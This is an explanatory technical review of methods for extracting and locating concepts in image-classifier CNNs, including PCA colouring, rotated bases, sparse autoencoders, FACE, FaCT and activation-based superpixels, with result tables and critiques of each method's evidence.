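Contrasts help show what differs between images. Bakken, Kvam and colleagues (2020) display them as colours in *Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They apply PCA to the last convolutional layer for a small batch of images and show each patch's scores on the first three components as amounts of red, green and blue. They then enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and multiply it by the summed activations of the earlier layers, which darkens the background. Those earlier layers have finer grids, so crisp outlines in the picture don't mean the components are equally precise.

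When PCA was applied to six photographs of dogs and cats, VGG-16's components gave different colours to dogs, cats and background. With a single photograph, the colours separated ears and noses instead, because PCA could capture only the variation within that image. A network with random weights produced a completely different picture, so the colours depend on what the network has learned, not just on edges in the photograph.

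Bakken and colleagues also used the method to look into mistakes. VGG-16 had classified a springer spaniel standing in water as a goose, so they put the photograph in a batch with three correctly classified spaniels and three geese. The dog's head had the same colour as the other spaniels, but the rest of its body did not, and they concluded that the water hiding its body was probably to blame. This is plausible, but PCA can't confirm it because, as they point out, the colours have no direct connection to the classification.

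### Turning the axes until few features are active

Many channels respond to several unrelated things, but other directions in the feature space may each correspond more clearly to one concept. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched for such directions in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*. A patch of a red car shows a car, not a plane or the sky, and it is red, not white. If each direction stood for one such concept, only a few directions should be active in any patch. They look for the rotation of the axes that comes closest to this pattern.

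Each new axis wᵢ has a threshold bᵢ, and together they form a detector. For an activation vector x, its output is

yᵢ = σ((wᵢ·x − bᵢ) / Mᵢ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and Mᵢ controls how sharply the output switches on at the threshold. Dividing the outputs by their sum gives shares qᵢ, and the method minimises the entropy of the shares, −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, averaged over all patches. The entropy is 0 if one detector has the entire share and 2 if four detectors have equal shares.

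Low entropy does not ensure that any detector is strongly active, because multiplying all the outputs by 0.35 leaves their shares unchanged. A second term in the objective therefore rewards strong outputs from the leading detectors. A third penalises detectors that are active in too few patches, since otherwise one detector could be the most active in every patch. A fourth favours a wide margin between patches with and without the concept. Without the third term, the features scored worse than the plain channels on one of the two interpretability measures.

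The method returns as many axes as there are channels, 512 for ResNet-18. A rotation loses no information, so the scores on all the axes reproduce the activations exactly, which a dozen NMF factors can't do. But 512 features are a lot for one explanation, and if the network uses superposition, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

Doumanoglou and colleagues defend the right angles by considering pairs of concepts. If "car" and "red" are independent, an angle below 90° would make some red patches count as cars. Mutually exclusive concepts could have wider angles, but when the researchers spread more than 64 directions as far apart as possible, nearly all the angles were close to 90°. They acknowledge that concepts that occur together, such as a car and its door, don't fit the scheme.

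They also measured the angles between directions trained on labels without this constraint. In ResNet-18, the average was 85.67°, which they take as support. This support is weak because angles between random directions in 512 dimensions average 90° and are mostly within 5° of that. The closest pair of trained directions was only 45.5° apart, so some labelled concepts partly share a direction.

### Better on one measure, worse on the other

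Doumanoglou and colleagues scored the features on a dataset with outlined concepts. They gave each feature the label whose outlines it matched best on one part of the dataset, and measured the overlap (IoU) on another part. Their first measure, S¹, amounts to the sum of these overlaps over all features. The second, S², counts only the best feature for each label, so a set with many duplicates scores lower.

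They compared their rotation with a supervised method from 2018 that trains one direction for each of 660 labelled objects and parts. The rotation did significantly better on S¹ and the supervised directions did significantly better on S², most clearly in ResNet-18.

Doumanoglou and colleagues attribute both results to duplicate axes. The rotation can assign several axes to one concept, and the sparsity term encourages these axes to cover different patches. The researchers suggest that this exposes a limitation of supervised methods, which assume a single direction per concept. Duplication also leaves fewer axes for other concepts.

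S¹ also favours unsupervised features because each one is given whichever label fits it best, while a supervised direction has to detect the concept it was trained for, however difficult. In VGG-16, even the plain channels, which had not been optimised for interpretability, beat the supervised directions on S¹. S² is a more relevant measure if an explanation should cover many different things, and training with labels still improved S².

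In *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*, Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens (2024) added a term that uses the network's predictions. For every patch, they move the activations against the active features until those features fall to around their thresholds, and favour rotations where this makes the network's prediction as uncertain as possible. S² rose from 28.39 to 31.53 in ResNet-18 and from 18.47 to 26.94 in ResNet-50, a relative gain of 45.8%. The ResNet-50 result is more convincing because the researchers reused settings they had tuned on labelled data for other networks. In VGG-16, the gain was tiny, and the final score of 12.11 was barely above the plain channels' 11.86. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that the comparison with the supervised method came out much as before.

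### Separate directions for reading and writing

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025), the next version of the method, no longer requires the feature directions to be at right angles to each other. It learns two directions for each feature. The writing direction is what the network adds to an activation vector when the feature is present, and the reading direction is used to measure how much of the feature is there.

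The fur and grass example shows why the writing and reading directions differ. Fur adds (2,1,0) to a patch, so that is its writing direction. But the dot product of a patch with (2,1,0) also picks up grass, because fur and grass share the middle channel. The dot product with the reading direction, (0.5,0,0), ignores grass and gives the exact amounts of fur in the four patches, which are 2, 1, 0 and 1. The reading direction shows where the fur is, and the writing direction shows how changing the amount of fur would affect the prediction.

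The researchers tested the method on artificial data whose writing directions had negative entries and were not at right angles, and it recovered all three concepts. They argue that the older methods must fail here because NMF returns only non-negative factors, k-means centres stay among the all-positive data, and PCA directions are always at right angles. The reasoning is sound, but they built the data to match their model of how networks store concepts.

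They also ran it on real networks, including a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The table gives the results for 448 features, using the variant of the new method that scored higher on interpretability.

| Measure | PCA | NMF | Direction pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with an active feature | 75% | 51% | 86% |
| Active features per patch | 8.89 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| Precision for the assigned label | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
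| S¹ | 18.06 | 31.77 | 47.50 |
| S² | 5.62 | 18.16 | 32.07 |
| Average influence on predictions | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

PCA covers more patches than NMF, but it uses almost nine active features per patch and does much worse on precision, S¹ and S². The new method does best on the first five rows, but the top two partly measure what it was trained to do, which is to cover most patches with few active features. The order is reversed in the last row, which measures how consistently a shift along a feature changes the class probabilities, so the features that best match human labels are not the ones to which the network responds most consistently.

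We can learn little from the NMF column about NMF as most people use it, because with 448 factors for 512 channels, the factors can stay close to the channels. The factors and channels do have similar scores. Doumanoglou and colleagues say they can't compare their results directly with earlier work, which extracted features from one class at a time.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Active features per patch or segment | Signs | Usual images | Repeatable |
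|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (k-means) | One | Non-negative after ReLU | One class | Depends on random start |
| SPACE (OPTICS) | One or none | Signed, after PCA | One class | No random start in the clustering |
| PCA | Nearly all | Signed | Any batch | Yes, apart from flipped signs |
| NMF | Several | Non-negative | One class or mixed | Depends on random start |
| Rotated axes, direction pairs | A few | Signed | Shared by all classes | Not guaranteed |

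Whether a patch can have several features matters most where things overlap, as with a paw on a lawn or a striped shirt. If each patch gets only one label, the other features in it can't receive any credit for the prediction. Whether a method accepts negative values also affects which networks it can be used on. EfficientNet's activation function, for example, lets negative values through, so Doumanoglou and colleagues had to leave NMF out of their comparison on that network.

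Researchers usually apply clustering and NMF to one class at a time, according to *FACE* (2025). *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, by Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, also works class by class, using decomposition to find concepts so that the user's expectations don't shape them. More of the features can then describe details of the class, such as the spines of a lionfish. But the wheels of a police van and the wheels of a taxi become two unrelated features, which someone has to match before asking why the network preferred one class to the other. Features shared across classes avoid the matching, but there are hundreds of directions, most of them irrelevant to any one image.

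K-means and NMF start from random values, so their results can vary between runs, but one can run them many times and keep the solution with the lowest error. The rotation search always starts from the channel axes, but it improves the rotation gradually and may not reach the best one. PCA gives the same components each time it is run on the same images, but those components depend on the images as well as the network. Adding one photograph to Bakken and colleagues' batch can change what red stands for in all the others.

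## Learning a feature dictionary with sparse autoencoders or a loss on the output

Rotating the axes of a layer with 512 channels gives 512 features, regardless of how many the network represents. Another option is to train a second network that converts activations into a list of features, called a dictionary, and back. Its designers choose the number of features and whether the conversion must preserve the activations or the predictions made from them.

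### An early explainer network

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks*, attached such a translator, which they call an explainer, to a middle layer of a trained CNN. The CNN itself stays unchanged. The explainer's encoder has two tracks. Training pushes the filters in one track towards object parts, such as a bird's head, while the other track picks up textures and anything else the first can't express. The encoder then mixes the two outputs:

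x = p · x_parts + (1 − p) · x_other,

where p is a learned number between 0 and 1. From this mixture, the decoder tries to reproduce the activations of two later layers, close to the CNN's output. The loss for each image is

reconstruction error − η log p + Σ (filter loss),

where the second term favours the parts track and the third compares each filter's map with a set of templates. For a 14 × 14 grid, there are 196 templates with a single peak, one for each position, and one template for images without the object. A filter does well if each of its maps matches exactly one template.

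The filter loss needs no labels for parts such as heads, but it makes the strong assumption that a feature is compact and occurs at most once per image. Zhang and colleagues therefore count the left and right eyes as two different parts. They reason that a shape repeated all over an object is more likely to be a texture than a part, so a dalmatian's spots would end up in the other track.

The tests covered AlexNet and three VGG networks, all trained on images of animals. Instability was measured as how much the distance between a filter's peak and annotated landmarks varied from image to image. For a VGG-16 trained to recognise birds, it fell from 0.137 in the CNN's own filters to 0.049 in the explainer's. For a VGG-16 trained to distinguish six animals, it fell only from 0.128 to 0.109.

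The parts track supplied between 58% and 96% of the mixture, but this doesn't show how much the CNNs relied on parts, because training with this loss pushes that share (p) up. The reconstruction term limits the distortion. When the researchers fed the explainer's output back into the six-animal VGG-16, the network's error rose only from 2.03% to 2.17%.

They also trained a version on the correct labels instead of the CNN's activations. With VGG-M, this version had an error rate of 5.22%, compared with 6.12% for the CNN it was attached to. They didn't regard its features as an explanation of the CNN, since it had learned from the labels.

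### Why a layer may hold more features than channels

The explainer has as many filters in each layer as the CNN layer has channels, which is too few if the CNN uses superposition to represent more features than it has channels. A layer with c channels can have at most c perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with these. The layer can still represent overlapping features if only a few features occur in any one patch.

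For example, suppose a layer has four channels and each feature raises two of them equally. There are six ways to choose two channels out of four, so the layer can hold six features, such as (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0). Each channel belongs to three features and therefore looks polysemantic. To read the amount of (1,1,0,0) in a patch, one adds the first two channels, subtracts the other two, halves the result and replaces it with zero if it is negative. For the activation vector (2,1,1,0), this method gives 1 for both (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0), and 0 for the other four. This is correct because those two features add up to (2,1,1,0).

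The scheme fails when two features without a common channel occur together. If (1,1,0,0) is fur and (0,0,1,1) is grass, a paw on a lawn gives (1,1,1,1), and all six readings are 0. Two other pairs of features add up to the same vector, so no algorithm could determine from this vector alone which pair was present. A network could use such a code safely only for features that rarely occur together.

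A rotation would find at most four of these six directions. NMF with four factors could reproduce every patch perfectly by returning the four channels, so minimizing the error would not require it to find any other directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one layer of features, usually several times as many as the channels it describes. For an activation vector x, its encoder computes a code for every feature,

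fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

and its decoder uses the codes to rebuild the vector:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i in activation space. The encoder's wᵢ and the decoder's dᵢ correspond to the reading and writing directions that Doumanoglou and colleagues learned for each feature. In the four-channel example, wᵢ = (½,½,−½,−½) reads the feature with direction dᵢ = (1,1,0,0), and all biases b are zero.

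Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

over a large set of activation vectors. The second term is the sparsity penalty, often called an L1 penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could copy each channel into a feature of its own and have no error at all. With the penalty, copying (2,1,1,0) costs 4λ, while describing it by its two features costs only about 2.8λ.

The penalty also shrinks the codes. If a patch contains a single feature with strength a and a direction of length 1, the loss for a code f is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The code is therefore too small by λ/2, and features weaker than λ/2 get a code of zero. A variant called TopK avoids this by minimising only the reconstruction error, while keeping the k largest codes for each patch and setting the rest to zero. But it uses as many features for a patch of empty sky as for a patch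 of a crowded street.

SAE codes are non-negative, like the amounts in NMF. An SAE computes each code directly with one weighted sum, which is faster than fitting the amounts to each new patch, as NMF does, but may not give the best fit. An SAE's directions can contain negative entries, so features can cancel in a channel, and it also works on layers with negative activations. Nearly all of an SAE's several thousand codes are zero for a given patch, whereas a patch in a typical NMF explanation may contain some of each of a dozen factors.

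### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Researchers developed this use of SAEs mostly on language models. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied them to five early layers of InceptionV1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet. Researchers had already spent years studying this network's neurons (here, channels) one by one, but had struggled to interpret the polysemantic ones.

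The SAEs had twice as many features as channels in the first of the five layers and eight times as many in the last two. Gorton trained them on activations from ten positions in every ImageNet training image. Most positions, such as those in the background, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often to save computation. The features therefore reflect the layer's strong activations, which may differ from the ones that matter for the output.

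Some neurons that had been hard to interpret turned out to be mixtures of features. The SAE split one neuron, which earlier researchers couldn't categorise, into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts and more complex line patterns. Another neuron responded to boundaries, most strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE split it into a general boundary detector and a separate one for fur. Gorton looked at images from ten levels of each feature's activation to avoid being misled by the most striking examples.

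The best-known neurons in InceptionV1 each detect curves at a particular orientation, but at some orientations no neuron responds. Gorton tested neurons and features on artificial curves with a range of angles and radii. Some features matched the known detectors, and others responded at several of the missing orientations. This is good evidence that the layer represents curves in combinations of neurons, because the artificial images differ only in controlled ways.

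A "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into three features: two single-curve detectors and another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with larger sparsity penalties. The double-curve feature got weaker and the single-curve features got stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the analyst's choice of sparsity penalty affects which features the layer appears to contain.

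InceptionV1 splits these later layers into parallel branches with windows of different sizes. Gorton had trained SAEs on one branch at a time, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. In a new SAE trained on all the branches of one layer, even the feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Gorton concludes that the features already found remain valid, but that SAEs trained on a single branch miss others. *The Missing Curve Detectors* is a self-described "very early report" that presents examples without a systematic evaluation and doesn't trace any feature to a prediction.

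Later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reported examples of superposition across a CNN's layers. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on the final feature stage of ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN, after it had learned to classify aircraft.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

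Two analysts who train the same kind of SAE on the same layer may get different features, and so different explanations of the same prediction. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compares five dictionary-learning methods on four large vision models and finds that small changes to the training data can change an SAE's dictionary significantly. Traditional methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

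The proposed remedy restricts where the feature directions can lie. In an ordinary SAE, a direction can point anywhere. In an archetypal SAE, each one must be a weighted average of real activation vectors,

dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, with every aᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = 1.

The rest of the SAE stays the same, so the restriction works with TopK and other variants. According to *Archetypal SAE*, the restriction reduces the instability.

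A stable dictionary is easier to reproduce, but the restriction can make it miss features that never occur alone, as the earlier example of fur and grass illustrates. If grass appears only in the patch (2,2,3), together with fur, every weighted average of the patches contains some fur. The dictionary then cannot include the pure grass direction (0,1,3), even if the network represents grass separately. An ordinary SAE could learn that direction.

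*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports how stable SAE dictionaries are for a CNN, DenseNet-121. Dictionaries from SAEs that kept 8, 16 or 32 features per patch had similarity scores of 0.76 in an early layer and 0.70 in a late one. The paper also quotes a score of 0.5 from *Archetypal SAE* for TopK SAEs trained from different random starts, though on other models and data. Dictionaries with scores like these can still differ considerably.

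### Adding the prediction to the factorization

A perfectly stable dictionary could still describe content that doesn't affect the output. Suppose a class score is ten times the second channel and doesn't depend on the third. An error of 0.1 in the second channel shifts the score by 1, while an error of 1 in the third doesn't change it. Yet the squared error is a hundred times larger for the third channel.

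*FACE*, by Bhusal and colleagues, addresses this problem for NMF. Its procedure follows CRAFT in factorizing crops from images of one class, but adds a term to the objective:

minimise ½‖A − HW‖² + λ · KL(p‖q), subject to H ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

Here p denotes the network's class probabilities for the original activations A, and q denotes those it produces when its output part receives HW instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), is zero only if p and q are identical, and the total absolute difference between them is at most √(2·KL). The multiplicative updates of ordinary NMF don't work with this term, so FACE takes small steps down the gradient and resets negative entries to zero.

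The researchers tested FACE on two CNNs, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, with 25 factors per class. They used 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five classes of COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and 4,000 from CelebA (a set of celebrity portraits). On CelebA, the networks had to recognise three hair colours and hats. The networks had classified all these images correctly. The table compares FACE with the two main NMF methods, ICE and CRAFT, and lower numbers are better throughout.

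| Network and dataset | Activation error: ICE / CRAFT / FACE | KL divergence: ICE / CRAFT / FACE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 0.296 / 0.451 / 0.497 | 0.359 / 0.240 / 0.220 |
| ResNet-34, COCO | 0.308 / 0.457 / 0.462 | 0.596 / 0.600 / 0.458 |
| ResNet-34, CelebA | 0.148 / 0.498 / 0.375 | 0.212 / 0.110 / 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.117 / 0.191 / 0.180 | 0.469 / 0.400 / 0.221 |
| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.111 / 0.192 / 0.166 | 0.631 / 0.793 / 0.296 |
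| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.135 / 0.247 / 0.156 | 0.121 / 0.160 / 0.022 |

ICE fits the activations best in every row but never has the lowest divergence, so a close fit doesn't guarantee the same predictions. Even the predicted class can change. With ResNet-34, CRAFT's reconstructions kept the correct label for only 40% of the train photographs, while FACE's kept it for every image in every class.

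It is less clear that the new term is responsible for these results. *FACE* recommends a small penalty for ImageNet, such as λ = 10⁻⁵, but in its test of different λ values on ResNet-34, adding the term never reduced the divergence it penalises. The divergence was 0.302 at every tested value from 10⁻²⁵, where the term is practically absent, up to 10⁻⁵. It was higher at every larger value, for example 0.420 at λ = 0.1.

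The starting values may matter more than the penalty term. FACE starts from a decomposition of the activations instead of random numbers, and for the class "golf" this lowered the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09. The penalty seems more useful on CelebA, where a far larger weight, λ = 10⁵, improved the results. The researchers suggest that matching the probabilities of four classes is easier than matching those of a thousand.

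NMF remains partly ambiguous even when the predictions match perfectly. If two sets of factors both reproduce the activations exactly, as in the example of fur and grass, the divergence is zero for both, so it can't be used to choose between them. Bhusal and colleagues may therefore overstate their result when they say that FACE reveals what the network relies on. For grey hair, CRAFT's top factor showed hair and FACE's showed facial features. The researchers conclude that the network uses the face, but two factorizations can divide the same evidence differently. They didn't test whether people find FACE's factors easier to understand.

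### FaCT: a network built around its dictionary

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues remove the mismatch between dictionary and network in another way. In FaCT, they place a TopK SAE after one of the network's layers and pass only the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers. These layers never receive what the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the predictions depend only on the extracted features.

To calculate how much each feature contributes, FaCT needs a special kind of network called B-cos. An ordinary layer computes weighted sums, adds constants and applies ReLU. A B-cos layer has no constants and computes

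(ŵ·x) · |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1),

where ŵ is a weight vector of length 1 and cos(ŵ, x) measures how closely the input x points in the same direction. For any given image, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so the layer acts as a weighted sum, and so does a whole stack of such layers. FaCT's SAE has no constants either. Each class score is therefore exactly the sum of the features' contributions, and each feature's strength is exactly the sum of contributions from the pixels. In one example, a feature for the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of the school bus score.

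Contributions that sum exactly to the output do not show how the output would change if a feature were absent. For example, with B = 2, ŵ = (1,0) and x = (3,4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 1.8, all of it credited to the first input. Setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the second input lowers the output even though its contribution is zero.

FaCT explains the predictions of a B-cos network with an SAE inside it, not those of an ordinary existing CNN such as a standard ResNet-50. It starts with B-cos networks that others have already trained, keeps their weights fixed and trains only the SAEs. Adding the SAE lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 3% and increases the time to process 50,000 images from 104 to 112 seconds. FaCT works on B-cos versions of two CNN architectures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and of a vision transformer.

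The dictionaries contain 8,192 or 16,384 features, shared by all classes. A few features in the early layers are active in every image. The researchers think these represent the average activation, which an SAE without constants has to store somewhere. Deleting these features makes accuracy collapse, but they don't help explain why one image got a different label from another.

To check whether a feature responds to similar things in different images, the researchers designed the C²-score, which has four steps:

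1. Use the vision transformer DINOv2 and an upsampling method to compute a description vector for every pixel.
2. Average these vectors over the image, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more to the feature.
3. Compare the averages from different images by their cosine, giving more weight to images where the feature is strong.
4. Subtract the result for randomly generated maps.

The final subtraction matters because random maps score 0.0005 when the images come from all of ImageNet but 0.40 when they come from a single class. Without it, a method like CRAFT, which is applied to one class at a time, would score high even if its maps were random.

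In the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's features scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of the B-cos network. In the third block of DenseNet-121, the scores were 0.39 and 0.11, and FaCT's features also scored higher in the transformer. They scored higher than CRAFT's too, but CRAFT ran on a standard ResNet-50, so the difference could come partly from the network. In contrast, Bağcı and colleagues had found that the features of a basic SAE on DINOv2 were less consistent than the raw units. The two results involve different networks, SAEs and measures, so they don't settle whether SAEs generally help.

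The C²-score also depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity, though it agrees fairly well with human judgement. In a study with 38 participants, every participant's ranking of late-layer features correlated positively with the score, and for 20 of them the correlation was above 0.7.

A shared dictionary lets us compare classes directly. DenseNet-121 classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, and FaCT's features for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball scores. CRAFT, applied to a ResNet-50 for the same photograph, found what looked like the same floor feature separately for each class, but did not link the two.

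## Turning extracted features into image regions

To measure a feature's effect by hiding part of the photograph, an analyst must choose which pixels to hide, but a late layer may give only a 7 × 7 grid of values for the feature. The analyst can enlarge the grid and apply a threshold to select the pixels, but the region's borders then depend on the enlargement method and the threshold as well as on the network.

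### From a coarse grid to a mask

Cafagna and colleagues enlarge their heat maps by bilinear interpolation, as Collins and colleagues did before them. This method sets each pixel to an average of the four nearest grid values, giving nearer values more weight. Suppose a feature has strength 4 at one position in a row of a VGG-16 heat map and 0 at the positions on either side. These positions are 32 pixels apart in the image. The enlarged row therefore rises evenly from 0 to 4 over 32 pixels and falls back to 0 over the next 32, which looks smooth but adds no information to the original three values.

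A threshold then turns the heat map into a mask. In this row, a threshold of 1 selects a strip 48 pixels wide, a threshold of 2 selects 32 pixels, and a threshold of 3 selects 16. The heat map provides no basis for choosing among these widths.

Collins and colleagues take one percentile threshold over all the images in a set, so a photograph in which the feature is weak everywhere can have an empty mask. A percentile taken separately for each image would always select the same share of pixels, even in a photograph without the feature. Cafagna and colleagues factorize each image separately, so they have no other images for comparison. They don't state their threshold.

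Collins and colleagues refine their blurry heat maps with a conditional random field (CRF), which labels each pixel as inside or outside the region. It balances the pixel's value in the enlarged heat map against agreement with the labels of nearby pixels that look similar in the photograph. This tends to move the region's border to a visible edge.

The refinement helped with whole objects in all five iCoseg image sets, but the results for parts were mixed. Overlap with the outlines rose by 4.7 points for cow heads and 3.0 points for cow legs, but fell by 1.6 points for the neck and torso of horses. One likely reason is that a whole horse usually has a visible edge all the way round, while no visible edge separates its neck from its head. A refined border comes from the photograph, so it is not evidence that the network separates what lies on either side.

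### The leftover mask

Unlike the squares of a grid, thresholded masks usually don't cover the whole image. Cafagna and colleagues test combinations of regions by keeping only the pixels of the selected masks in each test image. Pixels outside every mask would therefore be missing from all the test images, including the one with every feature selected, which should be the original photograph.

A "leftover" mask covers the pixels that fell below the threshold for every feature and counts as one more region. It doesn't represent any particular feature, so a large attribution to it shows only that something outside the extracted regions mattered. The other masks can also overlap slightly, which makes it harder to divide credit between them.

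For the photograph of a person drinking, Cafagna and colleagues extracted ten features and added the leftover mask. Three of the masks matched the face, the glass and the shirt. Several others marked edges and corners of the picture, which the researchers say happens whatever the photograph shows. They attribute this partly to CNNs' ability to represent spatial layout and partly to the factorization, which groups similar activations. Padding may also contribute. Convolutional layers usually surround their input with zeros, so the activation vectors at the border come from windows that include some of those zeros.

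The corner masks are of little use to someone who wants to know why the model answered "drinking", even if they describe the activations accurately. Each one also adds computation to the test. Cafagna and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 features and see no clear advantage in more, because a small number already captures the main content.

### Why a region is only an approximate location

A mask marks only the centres of the receptive fields. The surrounding pixels also influence the activations, so even a mask with a perfect outline would not mark exactly the pixels that produced the feature.

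If a feature for dogs' ears is strong just beside an ear, the mask covers some background and may miss the tip of the ear. Hiding the masked pixels can then leave part of the evidence in place. Changing pixels outside the mask can also weaken the feature inside it. The change in the output when the masked pixels are hidden therefore measures the effect of those pixels, which only approximates the effect of the feature.

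In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues trace a factor back to the pixels instead of enlarging its heat map. Ordinary backpropagation can't do this alone, because a factor's strength is the solution of a minimisation problem, not the output of a formula. They use the implicit function theorem to calculate how the solution changes when the activations change slightly. Backpropagation then continues from the activations to the pixels. This lets an analyst run existing saliency methods with the factor's strength in place of the class score. The resulting map takes the receptive field into account, but it has the weaknesses of the saliency method used. Turning the map into a mask still requires a threshold.

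### Neuro-Activated Superpixels

Earlier layers have finer grids and smaller receptive fields, so they can locate things more precisely, but they mostly represent edges and colours. One solution is to combine several layers. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) does this with a method called Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS).

Earlier region-based methods started from the photograph. XRAI uses several overlapping sets of superpixels and expands each superpixel by a fixed amount. *SWAG* objects that neither step takes account of how the network interprets the image, and adds a saliency map to the information from which it builds the superpixels. NAS builds them from activations alone. For each chosen layer, it carries out these steps:

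1. Run the image through the network up to this layer and record the activations.
2. Enlarge the grid to a common height and width by bicubic interpolation, a smoother relative of the bilinear kind.
3. Arrange the values in a table with one row per position and one column per channel.
4. Divide each row by its length, so that every row has length 1.
5. Divide everything by 1 + c, where c is the number of channels.

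It then joins the tables side by side, so that each position has one vector with values from all the layers, and groups these vectors by k-means. Each connected area within a group is a superpixel, so one group can contain several. In a photograph of a monkey, the white tail is its own superpixel but belongs to the same group as the white fur on the back.

Step 4 removes differences in activation strength. The two fur patches from the earlier example, (4,2,0) and (2,1,0), both become (0.89, 0.45, 0), so k-means no longer treats them as different. The drawback is that a patch with almost no activation, whose values may be mostly noise, counts as much as one with strong activations.

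The effect of step 5 is easier to see from the squared distance between two positions, which k-means uses to form the groups:

Σ 2(1 − cos θ) / (1 + c)²,

where the sum runs over the layers and θ is the angle between the two activation vectors in a layer. The last three blocks of ResNet18 have 128, 256 and 512 channels, so the same angle counts almost 16 times as much in the first of these blocks as in the last. Step 4 has already given all the layers vectors of equal length, so wide layers would not dominate simply because they have more channels. Step 5 shifts the balance towards the shallower layers.

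Boubekki and colleagues warn that too much weight on the first layers makes superpixels follow the edges in the image. Judging their examples by eye, they found that leaving out the scaling and weighting made the regions from ResNet18 and ResNet50 less meaningful, while VGG16 gave good regions without either.

### A person beside a car

The choice of layers and of K, the number of groups, can determine whether an object gets a region. Boubekki and colleagues illustrate this with an STL-10 photograph of a person beside a car. None of the dataset's ten classes is for people. With only the shallowest activations of ResNet18, the region borders follow edges, and a larger K just separates more colours and levels of brightness. Deeper activations give simpler, more abstract regions.

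Combining shallow and deep layers gave the person her own region at K = 5. With only the three deepest sets of activations, this took K = 10. With few groups, the method separated foreground from background, and she was part of the foreground. In another segmentation, the regions followed her outline but grouped her with the car's wheels.

Boubekki and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a hierarchy in which the person ranks below the wheels, because she doesn't help it label the picture "car". This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. When the method combines all five sets of activations, it weights each of the two shallowest about 62 times as heavily as the deepest, so her region may reflect her outline more than anything the network represents about people. The paper also describes the networks both as trained on STL-10 and as standard pretrained models, which usually means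 pretrained on ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs include people, so the lack of a human class in STL-10 doesn't show that the network never learned to represent them.

Two segmentations of this photograph with the same layers and K came out differently, which the researchers attribute to the random start of k-means. When they overlaid ten runs, the borders varied around a fairly stable average. Hierarchical clustering gives the same regions every time, and increasing K only splits existing ones. However, hierarchical clustering took 833 milliseconds per image, compared with 14 for k-means.

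*Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) measured how much classification accuracy drops with the finer regions. It applied nearly the same method to a ResNet34, but computed separate groups for each class. The method assigns each position in a new image to the nearest group from any class, then predicts the class with the most positions. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

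| Method | STL-10 | CUB-200 (200 bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| Groups from the last block | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| Groups from the last three blocks | 77.9 | 52.8 |

The groups from the last block preserve most of the information needed to identify the class. Adding the two shallower blocks makes the maps more detailed but loses much of this information, especially for bird species. Part of the loss may occur because Boubekki and Clemmensen also divide by the number of channels, which gives the shallower blocks extra weight.

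### How well the regions fit birds

To test NAS's regions on more than a few examples, Boubekki and colleagues used 5,794 photographs of birds, each with a box around the bird. They computed a saliency map for each photograph, averaged it within each superpixel and derived a box from the result. They counted how often this box's overlap with the true box (IoU) reached 30%, 50% and 70%.

They did this for five saliency methods. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a blank image and the actual one. LRP passes the class score backwards through the layers. Grad-CAM++ weights the channels of a late layer, RISE hides random parts of the image, and XRAI already uses its own superpixels. The table gives the percentage of photographs that reached 70% overlap before and after averaging within the NAS regions.

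| Saliency method | VGG16 | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9.7 → 10.6 | 9.9 → 12.3 | 9.9 → 13.2 |
| LRP | 44.9 → 36.7 | 24.0 → 33.0 | 29.9 → 33.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 29.2 → 42.9 | 9.9 → 31.0 | 10.7 → 29.2 |
| RISE | 11.5 → 38.3 | 5.7 → 12.7 | 7.4 → 17.0 |
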